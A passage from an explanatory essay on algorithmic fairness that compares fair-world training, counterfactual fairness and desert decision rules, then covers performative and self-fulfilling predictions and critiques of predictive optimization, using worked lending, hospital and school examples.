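In a further test, Leininger and colleagues trained models on real data and forced the groups' average predictions closer and closer together. Accuracy fell when they tested these models on real outcomes and rose when they tested them on fair-world outcomes. This shows that whether fairness conflicts with accuracy depends on which outcomes count as correct. But even if the bank's altered scores were perfectly accurate about the fair world, where it would earn 75, it would still have to collect its debts in the real one, where it loses 25.

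Leininger and colleagues also used 83,808 real mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. Warping cut the gap in predicted approvals from 19 points to less than one, with almost no change in AUC. But the data record whether the lender approved each loan, not whether the borrower repaid it, so the experiment cannot show what the extra approvals would have cost.

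### Changing the person or changing the world

Counterfactual fairness, an older proposal that Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017, also relies on an imagined world. It requires a model to give each person the same prediction they would have received had they belonged to another group, including any other differences in them that would have followed. In the bank's case, this means imagining that a member of B had always been in A, in a world that is otherwise equally unjust. Bothmann and colleagues instead imagine that the person is still in B but that being in B has no effect. They also train on outcomes from the fair world, whereas a counterfactually fair model learns from real ones.

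The lending example shows how much this matters if we assume that group membership causes the entire difference between the groups, and that a person would have the same rank in either group.

| Rank within the group | Real chance of repaying in A | Real chance of repaying in B | Counterfactually fair score | Fair-world score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 25 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Next 50 | 90% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
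| Last 25 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A counterfactually fair model must give the middle 50 of each group the same score. Of these 100 people, 70 would really repay, so the model's best estimate is 70%. That is below the bank's threshold of 80%, so the bank refuses all 100. This excludes 50 members of A who are good risks, and B gains nothing. With fair-world scores, the bank accepts all 100.

Bothmann and colleagues point out that fair-world predictions meet the counterfactual condition, but they consider it too weak by itself. A model that gave everyone the same score would also meet it.

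### Recovering the decision that people deserved

Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, have a more modest aim. They try to infer from recorded decisions what each person deserved given their actions, efforts or abilities. They suppose that behind each recorded decision there is a deserved one, which they call the "desert decision". Discrimination may have turned a deserved yes into a no, and favouritism may have done the reverse.

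Their main example is a well-known field experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés and gave each one a Black-sounding or white-sounding name at random. For one kind of job, let *q* be the share of résumés that deserve a callback, *a* the chance that discrimination denies a deserved callback to a Black-sounding name, and *b* the chance that favouritism gives an undeserved one to a white-sounding name. Then:

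callback rate for Black-sounding names = *q*(1 − *a*)

callback rate for white-sounding names = *q* + (1 − *q*)*b*

Two callback rates are not enough to determine three unknowns, so Zhang and colleagues add a variable that affects what people deserve but not how unfairly employers treat them. In the résumé experiment, this variable is the researchers' own classification of résumés as high or low quality. There are then four callback rates and four unknowns, because *q* has a separate value for each level of quality. Suppose employers call back 40% of high-quality and 20% of low-quality résumés with white-sounding names, and 20% and 10% of those with Black-sounding names. The only solution is that 40% of high-quality and 20% of low-quality résumés deserved a callback, discrimination blocked half of the callbacks that résumés with Black-sounding names deserved, and there was no favouritism.

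The method also assumes that no employer gives undeserved callbacks to applicants with Black-sounding names or discriminates against those with white-sounding names, and that whether an applicant deserves a callback does not depend on race once the other traits are known. Zhang and colleagues find that moderate departures from these assumptions do little harm, but large ones can change the results substantially.

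In the real experiment, employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, out of 4,870 résumés in total. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 1.6% of all decisions differed from what the applicants deserved, mostly because of discrimination. This discrimination was concentrated in applications for sales jobs, where résumés in one cluster had an estimated chance of about 60% of losing a deserved callback. An ordinary model trained on the employers' decisions would have rejected 65% of the résumés with Black-sounding names that would have been called back under Zhang and colleagues' rule.

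This is close to the measurement reading of equality. The method removes unfairness from the decisions but accepts differences, whatever their cause, in the traits that determine which decision people deserve. In Zhang and colleagues' loan example, those traits are income, debts and missed payments. The bank in the lending example already scores people in the same band alike, so by this standard B's lower-band applicants have no grounds for complaint against it. Zhang and colleagues do allow decision-makers to specify extra support for a disadvantaged group, which expresses the aspiration as an openly chosen number.

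### Who should pay for the difference

Fair-world training turns the bank's profit of 50 into a loss of 25, and critics can reasonably ask why the bank should give up 75 units. Bothmann and colleagues offer an answer when they discuss a defendant whose ethnicity raises the chance of rearrest through racial profiling. Society may decide that it should bear the consequences of such a wrong as a whole, rather than leave them to individuals. On this reasoning, the 75 units are part of the cost of keeping B's members out of steady jobs. B's members were already bearing some of the consequences, since the 50 additional borrowers include 25 who would repay and whom the bank used to refuse.

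This reply is a good argument for spending the money but a less convincing one for training the only model on altered data. A government that wanted society to bear the cost could guarantee the loans, but it would have to budget for 25 defaults among the 50 additional borrowers, and the fair-world scores would lead it to expect only 5.

Supporters can avoid this problem by keeping both the real-world and fair-world predictions. In *Privilege Scores*, Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues (2025) subtract a person's fair-world probability from their real-world probability to measure how much the person gains or loses from a protected attribute. They imagine a mortgage applicant, Amina, whose chance of repaying is 30% in the real world and 97% in a world without gender discrimination, which gives her a privilege score of −67 points. A bank could use the fair-world probability to decide whom to accept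 and the real-world probability to decide how much money to set aside for defaults.

That arrangement is similar to lower thresholds for disadvantaged groups, but it adds a stopping point. The college planner in Kleinberg and colleagues' model can go as far down group B's list as she likes, and their proof doesn't determine where she should stop. The fair world gives the bank a reason to stop at 75 loans to group B, because that is how many its members would have received without the injustice.

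The reply works less well when the harm is not financial. If a judge releases the man whose predicted risk fell from 83% to 30%, and he commits another crime, the harm falls on a particular victim, and society cannot easily share it. The fair-world figure seems more relevant to how much blame he deserves than to how dangerous he is.

Some supporters also appeal to European law. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued in 2021 that EU equality law aims at substantive equality, which requires institutions to help undo historical disadvantage and avoid adding to it. They call a fairness measure "bias-preserving" if it compares groups' error rates, because this means treating the recorded outcomes as correct even if injustice shaped them. They argue that the law favours "bias-transforming" measures, such as demographic parity, which do not treat the status quo as neutral. Leininger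 and colleagues see fair-world training as one way to put this into practice.

If Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell are right about the law, institutions have a legal reason to change their results. But the bank could also lend to 75 people in each group using accurate forecasts, so the legal argument is no reason to prefer altering the data to altering the decision rule. Fair-world training is also not an obvious way round American restrictions on separate thresholds. It uses one threshold for everybody, but only after analysts have altered people's records according to their group, and a rejected applicant from group A could object to that on much the same grounds as to separate thresholds.

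### Depending on a disputed diagram

Bothmann and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check a fair-world score against real outcomes. Leininger and colleagues propose an indirect check. They take models whose average predictions for the groups are increasingly equal and measure their accuracy on the altered data. If accuracy rises as the gap closes, they conclude that the altered data resemble the fair world. But the check mainly shows that the groups have become equal, so a bank that had moved up the wrong 50 of B's applicants could also pass it.

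It is hard to choose the right 50. All 75 of B's lower-band applicants have the same score, so the scores do not show which of them would have been in the upper band in a fair world. Even when applicants can be ranked, the method assumes that injustice leaves the order within a group unchanged. The people at the bottom of B may be the ones employers treated worst, and some of them might otherwise have been near the top.

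The size of the correction depends on the causal diagram. Leininger and colleagues treat every effect of the protected attribute as unjust, but note that other researchers would leave some in place. In the imaginary mortgage case, Amina's bank could argue that her low score comes partly from her choice of degree and career, and that this is a legitimate reason to rate her a higher risk. Amina could answer that social pressure on women shaped those choices. Yeom and Tschantz think neither of the two simple worldviews is likely to be true in practice, and propose intermediate ones with a parameter for how biased the data are.

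The bank's results depend heavily on how much of the difference between A and B its analysts attribute to injustice. If they attribute only half of it rather than all of it, 50 of B's members would be in the upper band in their fair world. Then 25 lower-band applicants move up instead of 50, and the bank makes 12.5 instead of losing 25. The bank cannot tell from repayment records which assumption is right, because half of the additional borrowers will default in either case.

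Supporters can reply that any policy on group differences depends on beliefs about their causes, and that a diagram at least opens those beliefs to criticism. They can add that a bank that makes no correction has also taken a position, which is that the whole difference should count against B's applicants. Both points are sound, and they answer anyone who thinks unaltered data are neutral. But they do not make the two kinds of model equally easy to check. A bank that is wrong about repayment will find out from the loans it makes, whereas it could use the wrong diagram for decades without finding out.

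### Whether race is a cause that analysts can remove

The diagrams of Leininger and colleagues place the protected attribute at the start of every path, with no arrows leading into it. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, briefly raise a problem with this, citing research in psychology and sociology which finds that unemployment, imprisonment and poverty influence how people classify others and themselves by race. If so, some arrows should also point to race, and analysts cannot treat it as a fixed starting point.

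Being Black in the United States partly means having a certain social position, which includes a family history and a likelihood of particular treatment by police, employers and neighbours. If that position is part of what race is, it is unclear what would remain of a person's race in a world where race had no effects, or what it would mean for someone to have the same race there.

Supporters do not need to settle what race is if they can name more specific causes. Bertrand and Mullainathan changed only the name on a résumé, so they could measure the effect of a racial signal on one decision without imagining the same person with a different race. The analysts in the lending example could likewise try to estimate how employers' refusal to hire B's members affected their incomes. This makes the causal claim much clearer but also narrower. Such studies measure one act of discrimination at a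 time, while Bothmann and colleagues' fair world removes every effect of race over a lifetime, and no experiment comes close to measuring that total.

### When moving towards an ideal makes things worse

Even a correct picture of a fair world might be a poor guide to action. Fazelpour and Lipton compare much of the work on algorithmic fairness to ideal theory in political philosophy, in which philosophers describe a perfectly just society and judge the real one by how far it falls short. They prefer the non-ideal approach of philosophers such as Elizabeth Anderson, who start from an actual complaint, ask what causes the problem, and then ask who ought to correct it and how.

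Closing a gap between groups can harm some of the people it is meant to help. Lipton and other researchers studied graduate admissions to a computer science programme, using a type of model that may not consider gender but must admit men and women at equal rates. To equalise the rates, the model favoured applicants whose interests were common among women, such as human-computer interaction, and marked down those in male-dominated fields such as machine learning. This disadvantaged women who wanted to enter the fields with the fewest women. The same reasoning from an ideal can lead people to oppose affirmative action. Colleges in a just society might have no reason to consider race, but ignoring race now would not necessarily bring that society closer.

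Fair-world training partly escapes this criticism, because its supporters have to say what caused a gap before they can remove it. Fazelpour and Lipton answer that a causal diagram still doesn't show who is responsible or what a new policy will do. In the lending example, employers kept B's members out of steady jobs, and nothing in the diagram shows why a bank should pay for that. There is a better case for making society as a whole pay, but a bank cannot raise taxes. Unless a government shares the cost, it falls on the shareholders and customers of the lenders that adopt the method, and other lenders can avoid the cost by not adopting it.

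More than one world also fits the definition of a fair world. Leininger and colleagues note that analysts can map ranks in either direction, since both remove the effect of the protected attribute. Mapping A's ranks onto B's would give 50 of A's upper-band applicants a score of 50%. The bank would then lend to 25 people in each group, so A's members would lose 50 loans and B's would gain none. Fazelpour and Lipton make a related point about a judge who denies parole to everyone regardless of the facts. The judge treats all the defendants equally but still wrongs them, because each has a claim to a proper hearing however the others fare. Preferring the world in which B's members rise to A's level requires some view of what applicants are owed, as well as how they compare.

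Anderson's approach lets people keep their ideals but treats each one as a hypothesis about what would solve a problem, which they should revise if it fails. The bank's hypothesis would be that lending to 50 more of B's applicants will leave B's members better off. Altered data cannot test this, because they describe borrowers whose past was different. Whether a loan helps someone with a real 50% chance of default depends on what happens to that person afterwards.

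## The view that predictions should be judged by the future they bring about

A bank often sets a borrower's interest rate according to its forecast of default. A borrower it considers risky pays more each month, which makes default more likely. People who hold this view conclude that such a forecast is partly a cause of the risk it describes. If two different forecasts would each come true once the bank acted on them, the bank cannot use past data to choose between them and has to ask which result would be better.

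### Prophecies that make themselves true

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1948) defined the term as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his imaginary example, a bank is solvent in 1932, but a rumour spreads that it is not. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because it cannot repay everyone at once. Anyone who spread the rumour could then cite the failure as proof that they had been right.

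Merton's main concern was race. After the First World War, many white trade unionists wanted to keep Black workers out of their unions because they saw them as strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions and many jobs, thousands of Black workers took the work that employers offered during strikes. The unionists were right that many Black workers broke strikes, but their own policy had helped to cause this. As evidence, Merton pointed out that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had since admitted Black workers.

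Merton wanted to break such circles by changing institutions, because he did not think education or goodwill would be enough. In the 1920s an average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations, and around the crash of 1929 the figure rose to 2,276. In the twelve years after the government began to insure deposits, it averaged 28 a year. Insured depositors have little reason to join a run, but insurance may not explain the whole drop, since Congress also passed other banking laws in the same period and the economy recovered.

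In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) adds that a belief fulfils itself only if a different belief would have led to a different result. He doubts that one of Merton's examples meets this condition. Merton held that white Americans spent little on Black schools because they thought Black children less able, and then took the children's poorer education as proof. Biggs suspects that the belief was more of an excuse for hatred and fear, in which case correcting it would not have led to better-funded schools. Likewise, changing a bank's forecasts will change its borrowers' futures only if the bank bases its decisions on them.

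### Forecasts that stay correct after publication

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could reliably forecast the economy in public, because people would react to the forecast and make it wrong. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that a forecast can allow for the reaction. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of later work on the problem, gives a simple version of their proof.

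Suppose a candidate would win 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like to support an underdog, so each percentage point by which a published forecast exceeds 50% costs her a quarter of a point. A forecast of 55% would therefore give her 53.75%, but a forecast of 54% would give her exactly 54%. If *R*(*p*) is the result that follows a forecast *p*, the forecaster needs a value for which

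*R*(*p*) = *p*

At least one such value exists if *R* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. On a square graph with forecasts along the bottom and results up the side, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right must touch the diagonal where forecast and result are equal.

The proof does not show that anyone can find this value. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know *R*, including how far people will believe the forecast. Each degree of belief has a different correct forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

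More than one forecast can also come true if published. If voters like to back a winner, a candidate forecast to get 40% of the vote might get 40%, but if the forecast were 60%, she might get 60%. A pollster who cared only about being right would have no reason to choose one forecast over the other, even though the choice would decide the election.

### Beliefs that help to create their own facts

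*The Will to Believe*, an 1896 lecture by William James, makes a similar argument about individual lives, that in some cases "faith in a fact can help create the fact". In one of James's examples, a person who waits for proof before assuming that a new acquaintance likes them is likely to seem cold, so the acquaintance may never come to like them.

David Velleman goes further with what he calls epistemic freedom. Holton explains in *Free Will XV* that Velleman thinks an intention is a belief that makes itself true. Someone who believes "I will walk home" walks home because of that belief. Had they believed "I will take the bus", they would have taken the bus. They could correctly affirm either statement beforehand, although the two cannot both be true. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* argues that accounts that let people form beliefs unconstrained by evidence face significant problems. It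 suggests instead that people seem free while they deliberate partly because their evidence doesn't settle what they will decide.

In Velleman's example the evidence favours neither belief. Berislav Marušić's book *Evidence and Agency* (2015) takes up a harder case, in which the evidence strongly favours one. A smoker who resolves to quit may know that most people who try will fail. Marušić argues that if quitting is up to her, she should decide whether she will quit rather than predict it. She may then believe that she will, on the basis of her resolution and her good reasons for quitting. If she merely predicts her failure from the statistics, he argues, she treats her own conduct as something that will happen to her.

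These arguments justify less optimism about other people. The bank doesn't control whether a borrower keeps his job, so it can't reasonably believe that he will keep it just because that would be good. But the bank does set the interest rate. When its analysts say that 30% of such borrowers default, they are describing partly the economy and partly the bank's own policy, and the bank can decide only the policy.

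### The mathematics of performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, founded the field that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner survey. Analysts usually assume that their model has no effect on the population it describes. Perdomo and colleagues instead let each model *θ* induce its own distribution, *D*(*θ*), which is the mix of people and outcomes that appears once an institution acts on the model. They call a model's expected error on that distribution its performative risk:

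PR(*θ*) = expected value of ℓ(*z*; *θ*), for cases *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

Here ℓ is the loss, a measure of the model's error on a single case. There are two ways in which a model can then be the best:

- It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower error on the data that it induces. Analysts who retrain it on those data will get the same model back.
- It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower performative risk. This compares each model's error on the data that the model itself would induce.

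Analysts can check stability with the data they have, but optimality is harder to check because, as *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains, it depends on what would have happened under models that nobody used.

Suppose a bank lends to 100 similar applicants. If it forecasts a default rate below 20%, it charges them a low interest rate and 10 default. If its forecast is between 20% and 80%, it charges a high rate and 30 default. If its forecast is above 80%, it charges an even higher rate and 90 default.

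| Forecast | Interest rate | Borrowers who default | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Low | 10 | 0.09 |
| 30% | High | 30 | 0.21 |
| 90% | Ruinous | 90 | 0.09 |

The error in the first row is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, with a default counted as 1 and a repayment as 0. The forecast of 0.1 is off by 0.9 for the tenth of borrowers who default and by 0.1 for the rest, so the error is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09.

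All three forecasts are calibrated and stable. The first and last tie for the lowest error, although one leads to 80 more defaults than the other. If the ruinous rate caused 95 borrowers to default and the bank forecast 95%, the error would fall to about 0.05, and a bank that cared only about accuracy would choose that rate. Squared error is low when outcomes are easy to predict, whether they are good or bad.

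The bank's history may determine which forecast it makes. If earlier managers charged this group a high rate, the records will show a default rate of 30%. A model trained on those records will forecast 30%, and each new year of data will confirm it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that seek a stable model reach the highest performative risk.

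History matters much less when forecasts have little effect on outcomes. Suppose a pupil's chance of passing an exam is 60% plus a fifth of whatever chance the school forecasts. If the school begins by forecasting 60%, then 72% of such pupils will pass. If it forecasts 72% the next year, 74.4% will pass, and the figures will soon settle at 75%, the only forecast that comes true. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining leads to a single stable model if outcomes respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss has a suitable mathematical shape. The argument that evidence cannot settle what to predict is therefore strongest when forecasts have large effects, and it would be a mistake to apply it to every prediction about people.

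An exaggerated forecast can still score better on accuracy than an honest one. If the school forecast an 83% pass rate, about 77% would pass, and the expected squared error would be 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the honest forecast of 75%. The error is lower because the exaggerated forecast pushes the pass rate further from 50%, which makes the results easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues make the same point with a biased coin.

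### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

Some forecasts are useful because they lead people to prevent the outcome. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of hospitals that predict which discharged patients will soon return, so that staff can help them avoid it. Suppose 40 of 100 similar patients would return, but home visits would reduce this to 20, and staff visit anyone whose forecast risk is at least 30%. A forecast of 40% triggers the visits, so only 20 patients return and the forecast looks twice as high as it should have been. If analysts retrain the model on these results, it forecasts 20%, the visits stop and 40 patients return. No forecast can match the result under this rule, because 20% of patients return if the forecast is at least 30%, and 40% return if it is lower.

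Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can pass demanding calibration tests, whatever effect the forecasts have, by making them partly random. The hospital could forecast 30% for a random half of the patients and 29.9% for the rest. Only the first half would get visits. Ten of them would return to hospital, along with 20 of the others, or 30 in all. The forecasts would pass any calibration test too coarse to distinguish 29.9% from 30%, but ten more patients would return than if everyone had received a visit.

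In Perdomo's example, the calibrated forecast has an expected squared error of 0.25, higher than that of almost any other forecast, while the best forecasts have an error of 0.01. This undermines a natural defence of ordinary practice, that a forecast must be good if it turns out to be right.

### Accurate models that harm patients

In medicine, this defence could lead to deaths. Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) that doctors can harm patients by following a model that still performs well after they start using it. They illustrate this with radiotherapy. The numbers in this version are invented.

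Suppose doctors have always given radiotherapy to everyone with a certain cancer. Of every 100 patients, 40 survive for two years if their tumours are fast-growing, and 70 if they are slow-growing. A model trained on these records correctly forecasts survival rates of 40% and 70%. The doctors then stop giving radiotherapy to patients with a poor outlook, to spare them the side effects. But radiotherapy works especially well on fast-growing tumours, and without it only 10 in 100 of those patients survive for two years.

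| | Before doctors use the model | After doctors use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours, out of 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours, out of 100 | 70 | 70 |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The AUC goes up even though thirty more patients die, because the model now more often gives survivors higher scores than non-survivors. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the model was a success.

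A calibration test would detect the error at first, since the model forecast a survival rate of 40% in a group where 10% survived. But once analysts retrained the model on the new records, it would correctly forecast 10%, and the doctors would seem to have been right to withhold treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors begin to use it is useless for their decisions, because either the doctors treat patients as they did before or the changes in treatment make no difference to the outcome. The researchers want hospitals to judge a model by what happens to patients when doctors use it.

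Someone who thinks models should forecast the world as it is could reply that the doctors misread a correct forecast. It showed how long patients live when they receive radiotherapy, but the doctors needed to know how much radiotherapy extends their lives. This is a fair reply, but anyone who makes it concedes that an accurate forecast of survival was not enough, and that the doctors needed separate forecasts with and without treatment.

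### Steering towards a chosen outcome

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce a model's performative risk. Learning fits the model to the population as it is now, while steering changes the population so that the model fits it better.

Suppose the bank has always charged the 100 applicants the high rate and now considers a model that forecasts 10%. On existing records, where 30% defaulted, this model has an expected squared error of 0.25, worse than the old model's 0.21, so the bank would reject it after an ordinary test on past data. If the bank instead used the model and charged the low rate, the error would fall to 0.09. This drop of 0.16 is the effect of steering.

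Institutions can also steer outcomes for reasons other than accuracy. Perdomo notes that developers can choose a loss function that measures the outcome. If the bank counted defaults instead of errors, the 10% forecast would score much better than the 90% one.

Michael Kim and Juan Carlos Perdomo studied outcome performativity in 2023, where a prediction changes a person's outcome but not the facts the model used to make it. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Kim and Perdomo start with data from predictions that were partly random and learn a model of how outcomes respond, which they can then use to find the best predictions for any of several goals. This method separates facts from values, much as the college planner in Kleinberg and colleagues' work ranked applicants before she set her thresholds. The bank's analysts would report that the low, high and ruinous rates lead to default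 10%, 30% and 90% of the time, and its managers would choose a rate.

That brings this view close to the first one. A defender of accurate forecasts can accept all three statements and say that the bank needs a good decision, not an aspirational prediction. This seems right for the bank, which can lower its rate without telling anyone what it forecasts. It is less convincing when people react to the forecast itself, as the voters did. The pollster can work out what would follow from publishing 40% or 60%, but the only decision left is which number to publish, and the pollster can't make it from evidence about the voters alone.

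Sebastian Zezulka and Konstantin Genin applied a similar idea to fairness in 2024. They argued that fairness measures usually describe a model's predictions at the time of training, but should describe how jobs, income and other social goods will be distributed after an institution starts using the model. They call this prospective fairness. For instance, an employment office might use forecasts of long-term unemployment to decide who gets a place on a training programme. It should ask whether the gap in long-term unemployment between women and men will be smaller under the new policy than it is now.

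Zezulka and Genin simulated such policies with records from the Swiss employment service. In some versions they made the risk predictions satisfy demographic parity or equality of opportunity, which here requires the model to flag equal shares of the women and men who would stay unemployed. These constraints made the programmes less well targeted, which hampered efforts to reduce both long-term unemployment and the gender gap. The result supports their claim that equal predictions can hinder equal outcomes, although the simulation depends on estimates of how much each programme helps.

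Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, recommend treating the introduction of any such model as a policy change and comparing it with what the organisation would otherwise do, such as leaving the decision to staff or following a fixed list of priorities. This comparison makes it harder to blame a model for problems that existed before it, or to credit it with an improvement that a simpler rule would have achieved.

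### When steering becomes manipulation

An institution that can steer people may do so for its own benefit. *Performative Power* (2022) describes how a firm with enough influence can move a population towards data it prefers. Suppose the bank loses 4 units on each default, and earns 1 on each repaid loan at the low rate and 3 at the high rate. It makes 50 units from the 100 applicants at the low rate and 90 at the high rate. A bank that steers for profit will therefore choose the high rate, at which 20 more of its customers default.

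Supporters can answer that the bank affects its borrowers whatever it forecasts, so it may as well do so deliberately and for good ends. But people may reasonably object to some methods even when they like the result. A borrower who gets a low rate knows the terms and can refuse them, whereas a school that tells pupils they have an 83% chance of passing, when it expects 77% to pass, relies on their not knowing its real estimate. Steering is easier to defend when it would still work if everyone knew about it. This favours changing interest rates, home visits and training places over changing the numbers people hear.

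### Learning what would have happened

To steer outcomes well, an institution has to know what each policy would cause, and its records may not show this. If the bank has always charged these applicants the high rate, it has never seen how they would do at the low one. Other customers may have paid the low rate, but the bank probably offered it to them because they seemed safer. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that analysts who have a record of each prediction can sometimes recover the effect of the predictions, for example if these were partly random or took only a few distinct values. The methods are no longer guaranteed to work when a model gives each person a score on a continuous scale with no random element, as many models do.

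The bank could run an experiment by offering the low rate to 100 of these applicants. The number of defaults would almost always show whether the true default rate was nearer 10% or 30%. If 25 defaulted, the bank would lose 25 units and learn that the low rate helps less than it had hoped. This is an advantage over fair-world scores, which nobody can check against real repayments. Experiments are harder to justify when the stakes are higher, and no hospital should withhold an effective cancer treatment to improve its forecasts. They are also slow for the largest goals, since it would take ten years to test whether ten years of lending would move more of group B into the upper band.

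*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) criticises researchers for treating the effects of predictions as a technical problem with an equilibrium to find, and calls for continuous institutional engagement instead. For the bank, this might mean lowering the interest rate a little, watching what happens to borrowers and adjusting it again. This approach requires less knowledge at the start, but the bank could easily stop at the high interest rate if small cuts did little and only a large one would bring the default rate down to 10%.

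### Keeping people's trust

A forecast can also lose its influence if people learn that someone chose it for its effects. Fybish and Susnjak report the philosopher Donal Khosrowi's view that letting values shape models in this way may make the models less credible, but that trying to cancel every effect of a forecast may give up benefits. Palacio-Vera finds that credibility matters most when people do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run. In such cases, a public forecast that everyone believes can come true even if the forecaster could not have predicted the outcome privately.

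The risk to trust depends on whether the forecast comes true. Investors who rely on the bank's forecast of 10% will see 10% of borrowers default and have no cause for complaint. But the school's pupils will see a forecast of 83% followed by a pass rate of 77% every year, and if they learn to discount the forecast, it will stop helping them. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes experiments in which arbitrary predictions continued to influence people who had seen them fail, so the pupils may not learn quickly. However, people who keep trusting predictions after repeated failures are also easier to mislead.

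Forecasters can often avoid the problem by saying what the outcome depends on. The hospital could tell its staff that 40% of these patients will return if they get no home visits, and 20% if they do. If staff then make the visits and 20% return, the forecast has come true, and staff have a reason to believe the next one.

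## The view that forecasts should not settle these decisions

A hospital that forecasts how many patients will return with and without home visits still lets forecasts guide its choice. Some critics think certain decisions about people, such as whom to jail before trial, should not depend on a forecast at all, whether it describes the real world or a fairer one. Some of them argue that forecasts are a poor guide to these decisions, and others argue that people have claims even a perfect forecast can't override.

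In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) imagines that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS's errors. Courts using such scores would still be locking people up for crimes they had not committed, based on a number those people could not easily challenge. Philosophers and lawyers have long disagreed about whether that can be just. Narayanan does not try to settle the question, but he points out that equal error rates would not settle it.

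### Rules built for accuracy

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make the broadest case in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They use "predictive optimization" to mean using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and then making decisions about them based on those predictions. A college does this if it predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the best predicted grades. Admitting everyone above a certain test score doesn't count, because the college's staff wrote the rule. Training a model to imitate admissions officers doesn't count either, because the model learns from past judgements.

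They illustrate the problem with an imaginary American state that replaces its minimum driving age with a model of accident risk. Accidents fall at first. But neighbourhood and wealth predict accidents, so fewer teenagers from poor areas qualify, and some families move to improve their children's scores. Parents can't plan when to buy a car. A teenager who fails can appeal, but doesn't know what to dispute. A fixed age of 16 is a cruder guide to risk, but everyone understands it and knows when they will reach it.

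Wang and colleagues searched 387 news reports, papers and other documents, found 47 possible real examples, and studied eight of the most consequential. These were COMPAS, HireVue's hiring assessments, Upstart's credit model, Facebook's suicide prediction, Optum's medical risk scores, the Velogica life insurance tool, an Allegheny County tool that flags children at risk of maltreatment, and a system that predicts which students will drop out. They checked each for the same seven flaws.

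| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, so extra teaching will not keep her |
| The target differs from what people care about | COMPAS's makers want to predict crime but can only count arrests, which also depend on policing |
| The training data differ from the people the model judges | The Allegheny tool has records of families who use public services, but not of those who pay for private help |
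| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A simple model with two facts about each defendant nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137 |
| Errors fall unequally on groups with different base rates | COMPAS gave Black defendants more false "high risk" ratings |
| People cannot effectively contest decisions | A glitch distorted some Allegheny scores, and the families did not know |
| People adapt to the measure | Job applicants fill their résumés with keywords from the advertisement |

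They found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every application, and concluded that developers should have to show that such a system is legitimate before anyone uses it. At present, critics usually have to show that it is harmful. A tool from Epic, a large American health technology company, is an example that supports this demand. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the tool, which predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it before a 2021 study measured an AUC of 0.63.

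The evidence is uneven, however. For COMPAS it is concrete on six of the seven flaws, while for Velogica all seven entries rest on related cases or on Wang and colleagues' own analysis. Wang and colleagues also chose the eight applications because they were important, so the survey can't show how often less consequential systems fail. They accept that a travel agency may predict who wants a holiday. They hold governments to a higher standard than private firms, and systems that impose burdens to a higher standard than those that hand out opportunities. By those standards, a bank in a competitive market needs less justification than a court.

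The first flaw is the most serious because better data will not fix it. In 2015 Jon Kleinberg and others proposed using forecasts of death to decide which older patients should get new hips or knees, since a patient who dies within a year gets little benefit from a painful operation. They estimated that passing over the 10% of patients at highest risk would avoid 10,512 futile operations and postpone 38,533 for people who would have survived the year. Wang and colleagues describe this as getting about 80% of the decisions wrong. That seems too harsh, because a one-in-five chance of dying within the year may be a good reason to let someone else go first. Their stronger objection is that a forecast of death doesn't show who would benefit most from a new hip. Some survivors have serious complications, and some patients would accept a high risk in return for less pain.

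### How much of a forecast is about the person

A score can seem specific to a person when it mostly reflects their background. In *Is Your Model Predicting the Past?*, Hardt and Kim (2022) developed tests called backward baselines to measure this. An auditor chooses background variables, such as place of birth or parents' education, finds the best prediction that uses only those variables, and compares its error with the full model's.

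In the lending example, suppose the auditor treats membership of group A or B as the only background variable.

| What the forecaster knows | Forecasts of repayment | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the applicant | 70% for everyone | 0.21 |
| The applicant's group | 80% for A, 60% for B | 0.20 |
| The applicant's band | 90% or 50% | 0.17 |

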